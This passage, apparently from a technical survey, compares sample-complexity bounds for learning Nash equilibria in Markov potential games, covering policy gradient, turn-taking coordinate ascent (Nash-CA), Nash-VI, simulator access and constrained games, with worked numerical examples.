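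*Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2024) reuses earlier estimates in a simpler way. In a one-step game, each player keeps a running average of its estimated costs, which gives some weight to the newest estimate and the rest to the old average. The player then moves a small fraction of its total probability to the action with the lowest average cost. With four players, this fraction is about 3% in round 32 and 0.2% in round 1,024. The new policy is a weighted average of two valid policies, so it needs no projection. This is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimisation method.

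The error of a single cost estimate does not shrink over time, but the error of the running average falls as $t^{-1/5}$. Dong and colleagues extend the method to Markov potential games and prove that the summed Nash regret over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{4/5}$, so the average regret falls to $\varepsilon$ after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-5}$ rounds.

They present this as an improvement on the earlier rate of $T^{5/6}$, which corresponds to $\varepsilon^{-6}$. But they acknowledge that the 2022 bound of $\varepsilon^{-5}$ already corresponds to $T^{4/5}$. They set that bound aside partly because they mistakenly think tabular congestion games cannot satisfy its assumption on features. One feature for each state and action is always enough to satisfy it. Their comparison also omits the $\varepsilon^{-4.5}$ bound.

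The method has other advantages. The players don't need to know the mismatch coefficient, whereas the step size behind the 2022 bound depends on $D^3$. Each player also has a guarantee of its own. In one-step games, its total cost exceeds that of the best fixed action in hindsight by at most order $T^{4/5}$, even if the other players behave arbitrarily. The price is a worse dependence on the number of players. Converted into rounds, the fastest-growing term of the bound is of order

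$$\frac{n^{7.5}A^5D^5}{(1-\gamma)^{15}\varepsilon^5},$$

where $1-\gamma$ stands for the smallest probability that an episode ends at any step. Going from two players to ten multiplies this term by about 175,000, compared with 25 for the 2022 bound if the other constants stay the same.

The 2026 bound of $\varepsilon^{-5}$ by Barakat and colleagues holds for plain policy gradient on their wider class of games, but it does not improve the exponent for Markov potential games.

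| Result | Order | What the bound counts | State coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Episodes of random length, one per update | Finite $D$ |
| *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* | $\varepsilon^{-5}$, or $\varepsilon^{-7}$ with a milder dependence on $D$ | Episodes of random length, in batches | Finite $D$ and sufficiently varied features |
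| Mao and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-4.5}$ | Episodes of fixed length | Finite mismatch coefficient |
| Dong and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | Rounds of play | Finite $D$, which players need not know |
| Barakat and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | Samples from the players' current policies | Finite $C$, relative to best responses |

None of these methods searches for states that the players rarely visit. Uniform exploration ensures that players try every action in the states they reach, but they may almost never reach a state that requires a long sequence of specific moves. In a corridor of 20 states, where one of two actions leads forward and the other leads back to the start, a player who acts at random has less than a one-in-a-million chance of walking straight through. The coverage assumptions rule out this difficulty by requiring that some episodes start in every state. The algorithm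 of Song and colleagues doesn't need these assumptions and uses only $\varepsilon^{-3}$ episodes, but its players must take turns to learn.

### Experiments on the distancing game

Leonardos and colleagues tested policy gradient on a game with eight players, four facilities called A to D, and two states. Each player's reward is the number of players at its facility multiplied by the facility's weight, which increases from A to D. If more than four players choose the same facility, play moves from the safe state to a distancing state, where everyone's reward is lower by a large constant. Play returns to the safe state only when no facility has more than two players.

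The players used 20-step episodes, batches of 20 and $\gamma=0.99$. They learned the same pattern in all ten runs with a common step size of 0.0001. In the safe state, four went to C and four to D, the largest groups that don't trigger distancing. In the distancing state, two went to each facility, which immediately returned them to the safe state. They also learned this pattern when each player had its own random step size between 0.00005 and 0.0005, but they did not converge consistently with a step size of 0.001. The theorem for exact gradients only covers step sizes up to about 0.000000016, thousands of times smaller than those that worked here.

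*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* repeats the experiment with the Q-value update, also with batches of 20. Its version of the game is more lenient, letting play return to the safe state as soon as no facility has more than four players. The Q-value update converged with step sizes of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005. With the larger two, it converged faster than the ordinary gradient did with a step size of 0.0001. These results are averages over three random seeds.

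The step sizes differ partly because one multiplies the gradient and the other multiplies the Q-values. Each entry of the gradient is the averaged Q-value multiplied by $d^\pi(s)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a step size of 0.0001 on the gradient is therefore equivalent to a step size of 0.005 on the Q-values in a state where the players spend half their time. A larger nominal step size is thus no advantage in itself. The main difference is that the ordinary gradient method learns more slowly in rarely visited states.

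In a further test, 99.99% of episodes started in one of the two states. Both methods became slower, but the Q-value update was less sensitive to the change, especially when that was the distancing state.

These experiments don't test the theorems very closely. Both papers plot the distance to the players' final policy, which shows that the policies converge, but neither plots the Nash gap. Neither varies $\varepsilon$ or the number of players to measure how the number of samples needed grows. The experiments have only two states, so they don't need features, and coverage is a minor problem. At $\gamma=0.99$, the first 20 steps carry only 18% of the total discounted weight, so the 20-step episodes of Leonardos and colleagues leave out most of the future rewards that the theoretical estimates include.

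The distancing game is not an exact Markov potential game, although it is a congestion game in each state. The closed-loop test from earlier shows this for the version by Leonardos and colleagues. Let the weights be 1, 2, 3 and 4, with play starting in the safe state. Players 1 and 2 each choose between C and D in the safe state. In the distancing state, player 1 always goes to D and player 2 always goes to A. Of the other six players, three always go to C and three to D. If players 1 and 2 choose different facilities in the safe state, each facility has four players, and play stays in that state. If they choose the same one, it has five players, and play moves permanently to the distancing state.

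Suppose both players start at D. Player 1 switches to C, then player 2 does too, then player 1 returns to D, and finally player 2 does as well. Their policies are back where they started, but their gains add up to −2,970 instead of zero, however large the penalty for distancing. A similar loop rules out a potential under the more lenient rule. The experiments are therefore encouraging evidence that policy gradient works in some games outside the theorems, but they do not test games that the theorems cover.

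### When players do not see the whole state

All the bounds above assume that every player observes the current state, but in many applications a player has only a noisy or partial signal of it. For example, an electricity user may know its meter reading but not the exact condition of its battery. A player's best action can then depend on its whole history of signals and actions, because older observations help it infer the hidden state.

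This undermines the argument that each player faces an ordinary Markov decision process while the others keep their policies fixed, because the others now react to their own histories, which the player cannot see. If the player's actions affect the others' signals, it would have to consider what they have observed and what they will infer from it.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, from May 2026, avoids this problem by assuming decoupled dynamics, the earlier condition that only a player's own actions affect its local state. Each player can then track its local state using only its own signals and actions, and the other players affect it only through the rewards. Under these conditions, independent learners can find an approximate Nash equilibrium with quasi-polynomial complexity, which grows faster than any polynomial but much slower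 than an exponential.

Costs of this kind are typical when policies depend on a limited window of recent history. With $O$ possible signals and $A$ actions, there are $(OA)^L$ different histories of length $L$, and a policy needs an entry for each. Suppose that the value of old information halves with every step. A window of $L=\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ steps then reduces the error to about $\varepsilon$, and the number of histories is

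$$(OA)^{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}=\Big(\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{\log_2(OA)}.$$

This is $\varepsilon^{-2}$ with two signals and two actions, and $\varepsilon^{-5}$ with eight signals and four actions, not counting the episodes the player needs to learn what to do after each history. The exponent grows with the number of signals and actions, so no single polynomial covers all such games. If old information loses its value more slowly, the window has to be longer, which makes the exponent larger.

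## Improving one player at a time

In policy gradient, all the players update their policies at once, so each must take small steps. If only one player changes its policy, the potential rises by exactly what that player gains, so the player can safely switch to a full best response. Song and colleagues used this observation to build Nash-CA (Nash coordinate ascent), the turn-taking method mentioned above, which was first posted in 2021. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ episodes and no assumptions about state coverage.

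### One round of Nash-CA

The game has $m$ players, $S$ states and $H$ steps per episode, and player $i$ has $A_i$ actions. The players begin with arbitrary deterministic policies. Leaving out constants and logarithms, each round then goes as follows:

1. The players follow their current product policy $\pi$ for $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Each player averages its total reward per episode, which gives an estimate of its current value.
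2. Player 1 learns while the others keep their policies fixed. It faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and runs a single-player learning algorithm on it for $H^3SA_1/\varepsilon^2+H^3S^2A_1/\varepsilon$ episodes. The result is a new deterministic policy $\hat\pi_1$.
3. Player 1 tests $\hat\pi_1$ against the others' unchanged policies for another $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The new average minus the old one is its estimated gain $\Delta_1$. Player 1 then goes back to its old policy.
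4. The other players go through steps 2 and 3 in turn, always against the same $\pi$.
5. If the largest estimated gain is above $\varepsilon/2$, the player who found it adopts its new policy, and the next round begins. The players discard all the other new policies. If no gain is above $\varepsilon/2$, the algorithm stops and outputs $\pi$.

In the earlier two-player game, both players receive 1 for (A,A), 0.5 for (B,B) and 0 otherwise. Suppose they start at (A,B). Player 1 would gain 0.5 by switching to B, and player 2 would gain 1 by switching to A. Player 2 has the larger gain, so only player 2 switches. In the next round, neither player can gain by switching from (A,A). If both had switched at once, they would have reached (B,A) and still received 0. If they start at (B,B), Nash-CA stops in the first round, so it can end at the worse equilibrium, as policy gradient can.

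### Counting the episodes

The algorithm's thresholds account for three errors. With high probability, each learned policy is within $\varepsilon/4$ of a best response, and each of the two value estimates used to compute $\Delta_i$ is off by at most $\varepsilon/8$. An accepted change has an estimated gain above $\varepsilon/2$, so its true gain is at least $\varepsilon/4$. The potential rises by the same amount as the true gain. If the potential ranges from 0 to $\Phi_{\max}$, the players can accept at most $4\Phi_{\max}/\varepsilon$ changes.

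When the algorithm stops, every estimated gain is at most $\varepsilon/2$. Player $i$'s true gain from $\hat\pi_i$ is then at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/4$, and a best response could add at most another $\varepsilon/4$. No player can gain more than $\varepsilon$, so the output is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

Learning the new policies dominates the cost of a round. Adding up step 2 over the players and multiplying by the number of rounds gives the total number of episodes, up to constants and logarithms:

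$$\frac{\Phi_{\max}H^3S\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^3}+\frac{\Phi_{\max}H^3S^2\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The second term is larger until $\varepsilon$ falls below $1/S$, so the cost grows as $\varepsilon^{-3}$ only at high accuracy.

The potential's range is at most $mH$, because the players can move between any two product policies by changing one player's policy at a time, and each change moves the potential by at most $H$. If all players have $A$ actions, the bound then grows as $m^2A$. If they also share a reward, the range is at most $H$, and the bound grows only as $mA$.

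The exponent is lower than for policy gradient for two reasons. First, an accepted change in Nash-CA raises the potential by at least $\varepsilon/4$, which leads to $\varepsilon^{-1}$ rounds. A small gradient step is only guaranteed to raise it by a multiple of the squared Nash gap, which leads to $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates. Second, players in Nash-CA explore only while they learn, so they never have to mix random actions into the policies they keep. This mixing added the fifth power of $1/\varepsilon$ to the bound in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*.

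The difference in the constants is even larger. In the earlier example with two players, two actions each and two states, that paper's formula gave about $3\times10^{21}$ episodes for an average gap of 1. With $H=10$ and $\Phi_{\max}=10$, the Nash-CA formula gives 240,000. Both figures omit constant factors, and the second also omits logarithms, but these are unlikely to offset a difference of sixteen orders of magnitude.

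The proof works for any accepted gain above $\varepsilon/2$, even if it isn't the largest. The players could therefore adopt the first policy that achieves such a gain and move on to the next player, stopping once $m$ players in a row have found none. This would discard fewer policies and leave the worst-case bound unchanged up to constants. It can also change where the players end up. From (A,B) in the two-player game, player 1 would go first and switch to B, and the players would end at (B,B).

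Guo and colleagues apply the same principle in smaller steps. In their sequential maximum improvement algorithm, each player computes a smoothed best response for the current state only, giving better actions exponentially higher probabilities. The player with the largest improvement adopts its new policy in that state, and everything else stays the same. They assume exact Q-values in their analysis, so they count updates rather than samples.

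### Why there is no mismatch coefficient

Bounds for policy gradient include a mismatch coefficient because a best response may often visit states that the current policies almost never reach. In Nash-CA, the learning player explores to find those states using UCBVI-UPLOW. This algorithm keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the long-run value of each of the player's actions, in every state and at every step. An action that the player has never tried has an upper estimate of $H$, the maximum total reward in an episode. The two estimates move closer together as the player collects more data. In each episode, the player picks the actions with the highest upper estimates, so it either earns a high reward or collects data that lower those estimates.

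A player who acts at random almost never crosses the earlier corridor of 20 states. An optimistic player gives untried actions the highest possible estimates, so it heads for the furthest state it knows and tries the untried actions there. It gets through the corridor in a polynomial number of episodes, even if every episode starts at the same end. Some states may stay out of reach because of what the other players do, but a state that the player can hardly reach even when it tries can add very little to what it gains by deviating.

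UCBVI-UPLOW is model-based, but it estimates transition probabilities only for the player's own actions, averaged over the other players' actions. This is why the bound contains the sum of the players' action counts rather than their product.

### A pure equilibrium that passes its own test

UCBVI-UPLOW always returns a deterministic policy. The players also start with deterministic policies, so Nash-CA outputs a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomizes. Policy gradient does not guarantee this in general.

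The theorem applies to the policy that the algorithm outputs, not just to the best or average policy along the way. The last round tests this policy by having every player look for a better response, and none finds one. The number of episodes depends only logarithmically on the permitted probability of failure, whereas Leonardos and colleagues' bound grows with the inverse fourth power of that probability.

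This test doesn't rely on the potential. Suppose the players run Nash-CA in an arbitrary Markov game, with a limit on the number of rounds and enough episodes per round to keep all the estimates accurate. If the algorithm stops before the limit, its output is an ε-Nash equilibrium with high probability. The potential is needed only to guarantee that the algorithm stops. In matching pennies, which has no potential, it would never stop at small $\varepsilon$. If a game almost has a potential, with an error of at most $\alpha$, each accepted change still raises the approximate potential by at least $\varepsilon/4-\alpha$ when the estimates are accurate. The algorithm must therefore stop if $\alpha$ is below $\varepsilon/4$.

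### Comparison with Nash-VI

The bound of $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes quoted earlier for general Markov games comes from *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2020). Its algorithm, Nash-VI, estimates the rewards and transitions for every joint action. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step and, in every state, computes a Nash equilibrium of a one-step game whose payoffs are the players' upper value estimates. The players then follow these equilibria for one episode to collect new data.

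Nash-VI's bound has the better exponent in $\varepsilon$, but it grows with the number of joint actions. The table compares the bounds for $H=10$, $S=10$ and four actions per player, with $\Phi_{\max}=mH$ and without constants or logarithms. The last column gives the $\varepsilon$ at which Nash-CA's first term equals the Nash-VI bound.

| Players | Nash-CA | Nash-VI | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
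| 2 | $1.6\times10^6/\varepsilon^3+1.6\times10^7/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.6\times10^7/\varepsilon^2$ | 0.1 |
| 5 | $10^7/\varepsilon^3+10^8/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.0\times10^9/\varepsilon^2$ | 0.01 |
| 10 | $4\times10^7/\varepsilon^3+4\times10^8/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.0\times10^{12}/\varepsilon^2$ | 0.00004 |

If only the first term of its bound counted, Nash-CA would need fewer episodes than Nash-VI whenever $\varepsilon$ is above the crossing. For two players, however, Nash-CA's second term alone equals the whole Nash-VI bound, so Nash-VI has the smaller bound at every accuracy. For five players, the second term is only a tenth of the Nash-VI bound, and the crossing stays near $\varepsilon=0.01$, a thousandth of the highest possible total reward. This comparison could change, though, because Nash-CA's second term has an extra logarithmic factor, which is about 40 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. For ten players,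 Nash-VI's bound is about 2,600 times as large as the second term without this factor, so the logarithm no longer matters.

Nash-VI also has a disadvantage in computation time, which episode counts don't measure. It has to compute Nash equilibria of one-step games with arbitrary payoffs. This problem is PPAD-hard, which means that researchers know of no polynomial-time algorithm for it and doubt that one exists. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Nash-VI may therefore not run in polynomial time. A player in Nash-CA only has to solve single-player problems, which is fast.

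### The price of taking turns

Nash-CA requires coordination, so it is not independent learning. The players need a schedule of turns, must keep their policies fixed while others learn, and have to compare their gains. They exchange little information, though, because each player learns from the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and reports only its estimated gain each round. For five players at $\varepsilon=0.1$ in the example above, the formulas give at most 2,000 rounds of about 40 million episodes each. The players would exchange at most 10,000 estimated gains in total, but each would spend four fifths of its time with its policy fixed.

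This coordination takes almost no effort for a designer who controls all the players, such as an engineer training a fleet of robots in simulation. The designer can also run a separate copy of the game for each learner, so that all the players learn at the same time against the same fixed policies. Training then takes less time but uses the same number of episodes.

If all the players share one reward, such a designer can instead treat them as a single learner who chooses joint actions, and run UCBVI-UPLOW on that problem. This finds a policy close to the best one overall, not just an equilibrium. According to the formulas, it also takes fewer episodes than Nash-CA when $\varepsilon$ is below $H\sum_iA_i/\prod_iA_i$. In the example, this threshold is 5 for two players, 0.2 for five and 0.0004 for ten. Nash-CA is therefore most useful when there are many players or their rewards differ.

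When the players are rival firms or drivers, nobody can enforce the schedule. No player can gain much by deviating from the final equilibrium, but players have no incentive to follow the procedure that leads there. A player may have to keep a poor policy for millions of episodes while a competitor learns to exploit it. If the player adapts out of turn, it spoils the competitor's data. It could also exaggerate its gain to get its change adopted first, and adopting a change that brings no real gain can lower the potential.

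Methods that count as independent often need some coordination too. In batch policy gradient, for example, the players update on a common schedule. Etesami has a second algorithm, besides the one for a continuing stream described earlier, that also freezes policies between scheduled updates. Its average Nash gap falls as $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds, again down to a floor. Neither of Etesami's bounds contains a mismatch coefficient, so players who can accept the floor don't have to take turns to avoid one.

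| Method | What the players coordinate | Order in $\varepsilon$ | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-VI | Every joint action | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes | Exponential in the number of players |
| Nash-CA | Turns, fixed policies and a comparison of gains | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ episodes | Players mostly hold still |
| Policy gradient in batches | Moments of updating | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ episodes | Mismatch coefficient |
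| Etesami's online method | Only the choice of algorithm | $\varepsilon^{-7.5}$ time steps | Error floor |

The algorithms with less coordination have higher exponents in their bounds, but these are upper bounds, so they don't prove that independence itself makes learning slower. Some games call for coordination anyway, because whether one player's policy is allowed depends on the others' policies, as when cars must not collide at an intersection. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) extends the turn-taking approach to such constraints.

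### Games with too many states for a table

The argument behind Nash-CA works with any single-player algorithm that finds a near-best response. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) uses this to handle games with very many states. Each player again has its own list of at most $d$ features. While the other players keep their policies fixed, a weighted sum of these features must approximate the player's averaged reward plus the value of the next state, for any value function. The earlier assumption for policy gradient had to hold for every product policy, but this one has to hold only for the policies that the others use during the run, although nobody knows in advance which policies those will be.

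The single-player algorithm keeps a list of its earlier policies and uses them to collect fresh data. It then fits the weights by regression and adds a bonus for combinations of features that it has rarely seen. It needs about $H^6d^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. There are at most $5mH/\varepsilon$ rounds with $m$ learners each, so the total is of order

$$\frac{m^2H^7d^4}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

Again there is no mismatch coefficient. If the features fit only up to an error $\nu$, the algorithm outputs a pure approximate equilibrium with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ plus a constant multiple of $\nu$.

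The exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ is the same as before, but the other factors are much larger. With one feature for each state-action pair, $d=SA$, and the bound grows as $S^4A^4$ instead of $SA$. Features reduce the bound only if $SA$ exceeds $H^3d^4$, which for ten features and ten steps means more than ten million state-action pairs. A single-player algorithm that needs fewer samples would lower the bound, since the bound is that algorithm's sample complexity multiplied by the number of turns.

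One-step congestion games benefit much sooner. With 20 roads, a player who can choose any combination of them has about a million actions. But when the other players' policies are fixed, each road has an expected reward, and the expected reward for a combination is the sum over its roads. Twenty features, one per road, are therefore enough to fit the expected rewards exactly. For $F$ roads, Cui and colleagues bound the number of rounds of play by $m^2F^2/\varepsilon^3$.

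They compare this with two earlier algorithms for congestion games. A decentralised one needs $m^{12}F^6/\varepsilon^6$ rounds, and a centralised one needs $m^2F/\varepsilon^2$. For ten players, 20 roads and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the new bound is 40 million, compared with $6\times10^{25}$ for the decentralised algorithm and 200,000 for the centralised one. In these games, central control achieves the same exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ as Nash-VI without exponential growth in the number of players. It is still unknown whether any algorithm can do the same in all Markov potential games.

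## What a generative model adds

When players learn from episodes, they rarely visit some states and rarely choose some actions, so their estimates for these are noisy. A generative model, or simulator, removes this source of noise and lowers the sample complexity bound for policy gradient from $\varepsilon^{-5}$ to $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Turn-taking methods gain much less because their learners already explore efficiently, and their bound still scales as $\varepsilon^{-3}$.

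### What the simulator changes and what it doesn't

In the earlier two-player game, player 2 chose A half the time. If player 1 chose A only 1% of the time, it needed 4,975 episodes of play to estimate the value of A with a standard error of 0.1. On a simulator, player 1 can set its own action to A and draw player 2's action from player 2's current policy. The reward is then 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so 25 runs give the same standard error, however rarely player 1 would choose A in play. The learner can also start runs in hard-to-reach states, such as the far end of the 20-state corridor.

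The averaged Q-values still depend on the other players' current policies, so simulated rewards go out of date when another player changes its policy, however many there are. *Gradient play in stochastic games* contrasts this with single-player learning, where data collected under any policy help to estimate the transition probabilities.

The simulator's samples stay valid when policies change, because the distribution of the next state for a given state and joint action is fixed. A learner could therefore store the samples and recompute the averages for any policies. However, it would need samples for every joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. Drawing the other players' actions from their current policies avoids sampling every joint action, but requires new samples after every policy update.

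### Estimating the gradient on a simulator

Barakat and colleagues analyse policy gradient with this kind of access. In an ordinary Markov potential game, one update works as follows:

1. For a player $i$, a state $s$ and one of the player's actions $a_i$, the simulator starts in $s$. Player $i$ takes $a_i$, and the others draw their actions from their current policies.
2. From the next step on, everyone follows their current policy, including player $i$. The run stops after $L$ steps, and player $i$ adds up its discounted rewards.
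3. The average over $M$ such runs is the estimate of $\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)$.
4. The players repeat this for every state and every action of every player.
5. Further runs from the starting distribution give an estimate of $d^\pi(s)$, the share of discounted time spent in each state.
6. Each player multiplies the two estimates, divides by $1-\gamma$ to get its gradient, and takes one projected step.

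Nobody has to divide by the probability of an action, so the players can drop forced exploration.

Stopping after $L$ steps leaves out at most $\gamma^L/(1-\gamma)$ of the discounted reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, values can reach 100, and 688 steps are enough to leave out less than 0.1. The number of steps needed to leave out at most $\varepsilon$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$.

### Where the fourth power comes from

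Let $\tau$ be the largest error in the estimated gradient, measured as the length of the whole error vector for all players. With a step size of $1/(2\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the smoothness constant of the potential, the earlier argument for exact gradients becomes

$$\Phi(\pi^+)-\Phi(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{G^2}{8\beta}-\frac{\tau^2}{4\beta}.$$

Here $G$ is again the length of the step divided by the step size. The potential may now fall, but by no more than $\tau^2/(4\beta)$ per update. Adding up $T$ updates bounds the average of $G^2$ by $8\beta\Delta_\Phi/T+2\tau^2$. Gradient domination then bounds the average Nash gap by a constant multiple of

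$$C\sqrt S\left(\sqrt{\frac{\beta\Delta_\Phi}{T}}+\tau\right),$$

where $C$ is the mismatch coefficient. Both terms must be of order $\varepsilon$. The first requires $T$ to grow as $\varepsilon^{-2}$, as with exact gradients. For the second, $\tau$ must be proportional to $\varepsilon$, and since averaging $M$ runs reduces the error as $1/\sqrt M$, this takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ runs per update. The product is $\varepsilon^{-4}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about 16 times as many samples.

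Barakat and colleagues present this as an improvement on the $\varepsilon^{-6}$ of *Gradient play in stochastic games*, but that method works without a simulator. In each round, the players keep their policies fixed and play one long trajectory. Each player counts how often each of its actions led from one state to another to estimate its averaged transition probabilities and rewards, then solves a system of linear equations for its Q-values. This works only if every state and action comes up often enough. The theorem therefore assumes that after some number of steps $t_0$, every state has a probability of at least $\sigma$ whatever the players do, and it requires each player to explore with a probability proportional to $\varepsilon$.

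The forced exploration makes each round long. The theorem requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps per round, and there are $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds. With two players, two actions each, two states and $\gamma=0.9$, the easiest case is when the next state is always equally likely to be either one. Even then, the formula gives about $10^{16}$ steps per round, before a logarithmic factor, to reach a gap of 1, which is a tenth of the possible range of values.

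Part of this sample complexity probably comes from the proof. If an action has a probability proportional to $\varepsilon$, a player needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps to see it $\varepsilon^{-2}$ times. The proof uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which doesn't account for the lower variance of rare-event counts, and this seems to add the extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$. Without that factor, the total would scale as $\varepsilon^{-5}$, with the same exponent as the bound that Barakat and colleagues obtain from played trajectories. The fairer comparison is between their two bounds for the same algorithm with and without a simulator, which differ by one power of $1/\varepsilon$.

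### The constants that remain

The sample complexity still depends on the mismatch coefficient $C$ when a simulator is available. The number of updates grows as $C^2$, and the number of runs per update also grows as $C^2$ because a larger $C$ requires more accurate gradients. The simulator can measure an action's value in a rare state very precisely, but the gradient multiplies that value by the visit frequency $d^\pi(s)$, so a player who visits a state 0.1% of the time still learns slowly there.

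The simulator lets the players choose where their training runs start. If they compute their gradients from a uniform starting distribution, $C$ is at most $S/(1-\gamma)$, even if real play always starts in the same state.

The derivation above gives a rough total. Using the smoothness constant $\beta=2\sum_iA_i/(1-\gamma)^3$ from *Gradient play in stochastic games*, and counting a separate batch for each of the $S\sum_iA_i$ pairs of a state and a player's own action, the number of simulated transitions is of order

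$$\frac{C^4S^3\big(\sum_iA_i\big)^3\Delta_\Phi}{(1-\gamma)^8\varepsilon^4}.$$

Barakat and colleagues' formula gives a smaller number of runs per update because their proof bounds the largest error in any single entry of the gradient, where a bound on the length of the whole error vector is required. The correction depends on the numbers of states and actions and does not change the exponent of $\varepsilon$.

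The earlier example has two players with two actions each, two states, $\gamma=0.9$, a potential with a range of 10 and a target gap of 1. A uniform distribution over starting states gives $C\le20$, so the formula gives about $8\times10^{16}$ transitions. The earlier formulas gave about $3\times10^{21}$ episodes for policy gradient without a simulator, and 240,000 ten-step episodes, or 2.4 million transitions, for Nash-CA. All three figures leave out constant factors.

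Estimating the Q-values more efficiently would not help much. Chen and colleagues show that evaluating a fixed policy to an accuracy of $e$ in every state takes about $1/((1-\gamma)^3e^2)$ simulated transitions per state. Plain averaging needs about $1/((1-\gamma)^2e^2)$ runs of length $1/(1-\gamma)$ per state and action, so the number of transitions is of the same order. The total is large because there are many updates and each requires high accuracy.

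### Constraints that the players share

Alatur and colleagues study games whose players share a constraint, such as cars that must not collide at an intersection. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the expected total cost $V^c(\pi)$ must stay within a budget $b$. A product policy that satisfies this constraint is feasible. An $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium is a feasible product policy from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to another policy that keeps the joint policy feasible.

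A common approach for a single learner is to maximise the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. With several players, this again produces an ordinary Markov potential game, so the earlier algorithms apply, but the solution they find can exceed the budget. In a one-step example from the paper, both players receive 3 if they both choose action 1, 4 if they both choose action 2, and 2 otherwise. Choosing action 2 together costs 1, and the budget is 1/2. The best feasible product policy has each player choose action 2 with probability 0.71, for an expected reward of 3.09. The best value of $\lambda$ is 1, at which both players choosing action 1 is exactly as good as both choosing action 2, even though the latter costs twice the budget.

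The failure has the same source as the difference between Nash and correlated equilibria. If the players flipped a shared coin to decide whether both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, they would earn 3.5 on average at an expected cost of exactly 1/2. The pricing method implicitly relies on such mixtures. A single player can turn a mixture of its policies into one policy with the same expected reward and cost, but several players who randomize independently generally can't.

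Coordinate ascent avoids the problem. The players start from a feasible policy and take turns as in Nash-CA, except that each learner solves a constrained single-player problem, for which Lagrange multipliers do work. Only one player's change takes effect in each round, so the joint policy stays feasible. Simultaneous changes could violate the constraint, just as two cars that each find it safe to go might collide if both go. A feasible starting policy can be computationally hard to find.

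The sample complexity depends on how much room the constraint leaves. The Slater constant is

$$\zeta=\min_i\,\min_{\pi_{-i}}\,\max_{\pi_i}\big[b-V^c(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big].$$

The constant $\zeta$ is the margin below the budget that any player can guarantee, whatever the others do. In the example above, a player can always choose action 1 and bring the cost to zero, so $\zeta=1/2$. The method requires $\zeta>0$, which is a strong condition with more than two players because, for example, a third car can't prevent a collision between two others that are bound to collide.

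With a simulator and one constraint, Alatur and colleagues reach an ε-Nash equilibrium with

$$\frac{nSH^8\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^3\zeta^2}$$

transitions for $n$ players and horizon $H$, leaving out logarithms and a smaller term. The learner may try out unsafe policies here, since nothing happens to anyone in a simulation. Without a simulator, they require every policy that the players execute while learning to be feasible as well. The bound then rises to

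$$\frac{nS^2H^{10}\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^5c^2}.$$

The constant $c$ is also a margin below the budget, but the learner now needs a policy that achieves this margin before it starts exploring. The margin $c$ can be at most $\zeta$. A larger $c$ lowers the bound but requires a safer initial policy. If $c=\zeta$, the bound for safe exploration is $SH^2/\varepsilon^2$ times the bound for simulation, which is a factor of 1,000 for ten states, ten steps and $\varepsilon=1$.

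Much of that factor may be avoidable. In each turn, the safe learner produces a long list of candidate policies and then plays each one for about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes to find the best. The learner's guarantee limits the candidates' average loss, so testing a few at random should be enough. The total would then grow as about $\varepsilon^{-3}$.

Alatur and colleagues tested coordinate ascent on a four-by-four grid where two players head for the same target and must keep the expected cost of collisions to at most 0.1. Coordinate ascent found policies under which the players collide once with probability 0.1. Under one of the pricing method's solutions, they collide every time. The players knew the transition probabilities in this experiment, so it does not test the sample bounds.

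### Coordinate ascent with a near-optimal learner

Without constraints, the player learning in each turn can use a simpler, model-based method described by Chen and colleagues. It draws the same number of samples for every state and action. This method achieves the best known bound for a single player with $A$ actions, which *Gradient play in stochastic games* gives as $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ transitions.

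What this would cost in a Markov potential game is a short calculation, not a published theorem. As in Nash-CA, there are at most $4\Delta_\Phi/\varepsilon$ accepted changes, and in every round each player must find a response within $\varepsilon/4$ of the best. To sample its averaged process, player $i$ picks a state and its own action, draws the others' actions from their fixed policies and queries the simulator. Adding up the players and multiplying by the number of rounds gives, up to constants and logarithms,

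$$\frac{S\sum_iA_i\,\Delta_\Phi}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^3}.$$

Estimating the averaged rewards and testing the new policies add only smaller terms. The formula has no mismatch coefficient, because the learned response is nearly optimal from every state. In the example with two players and two states, the formula gives 80,000 transitions, compared with $8\times10^{16}$ for policy gradient on the same simulator.

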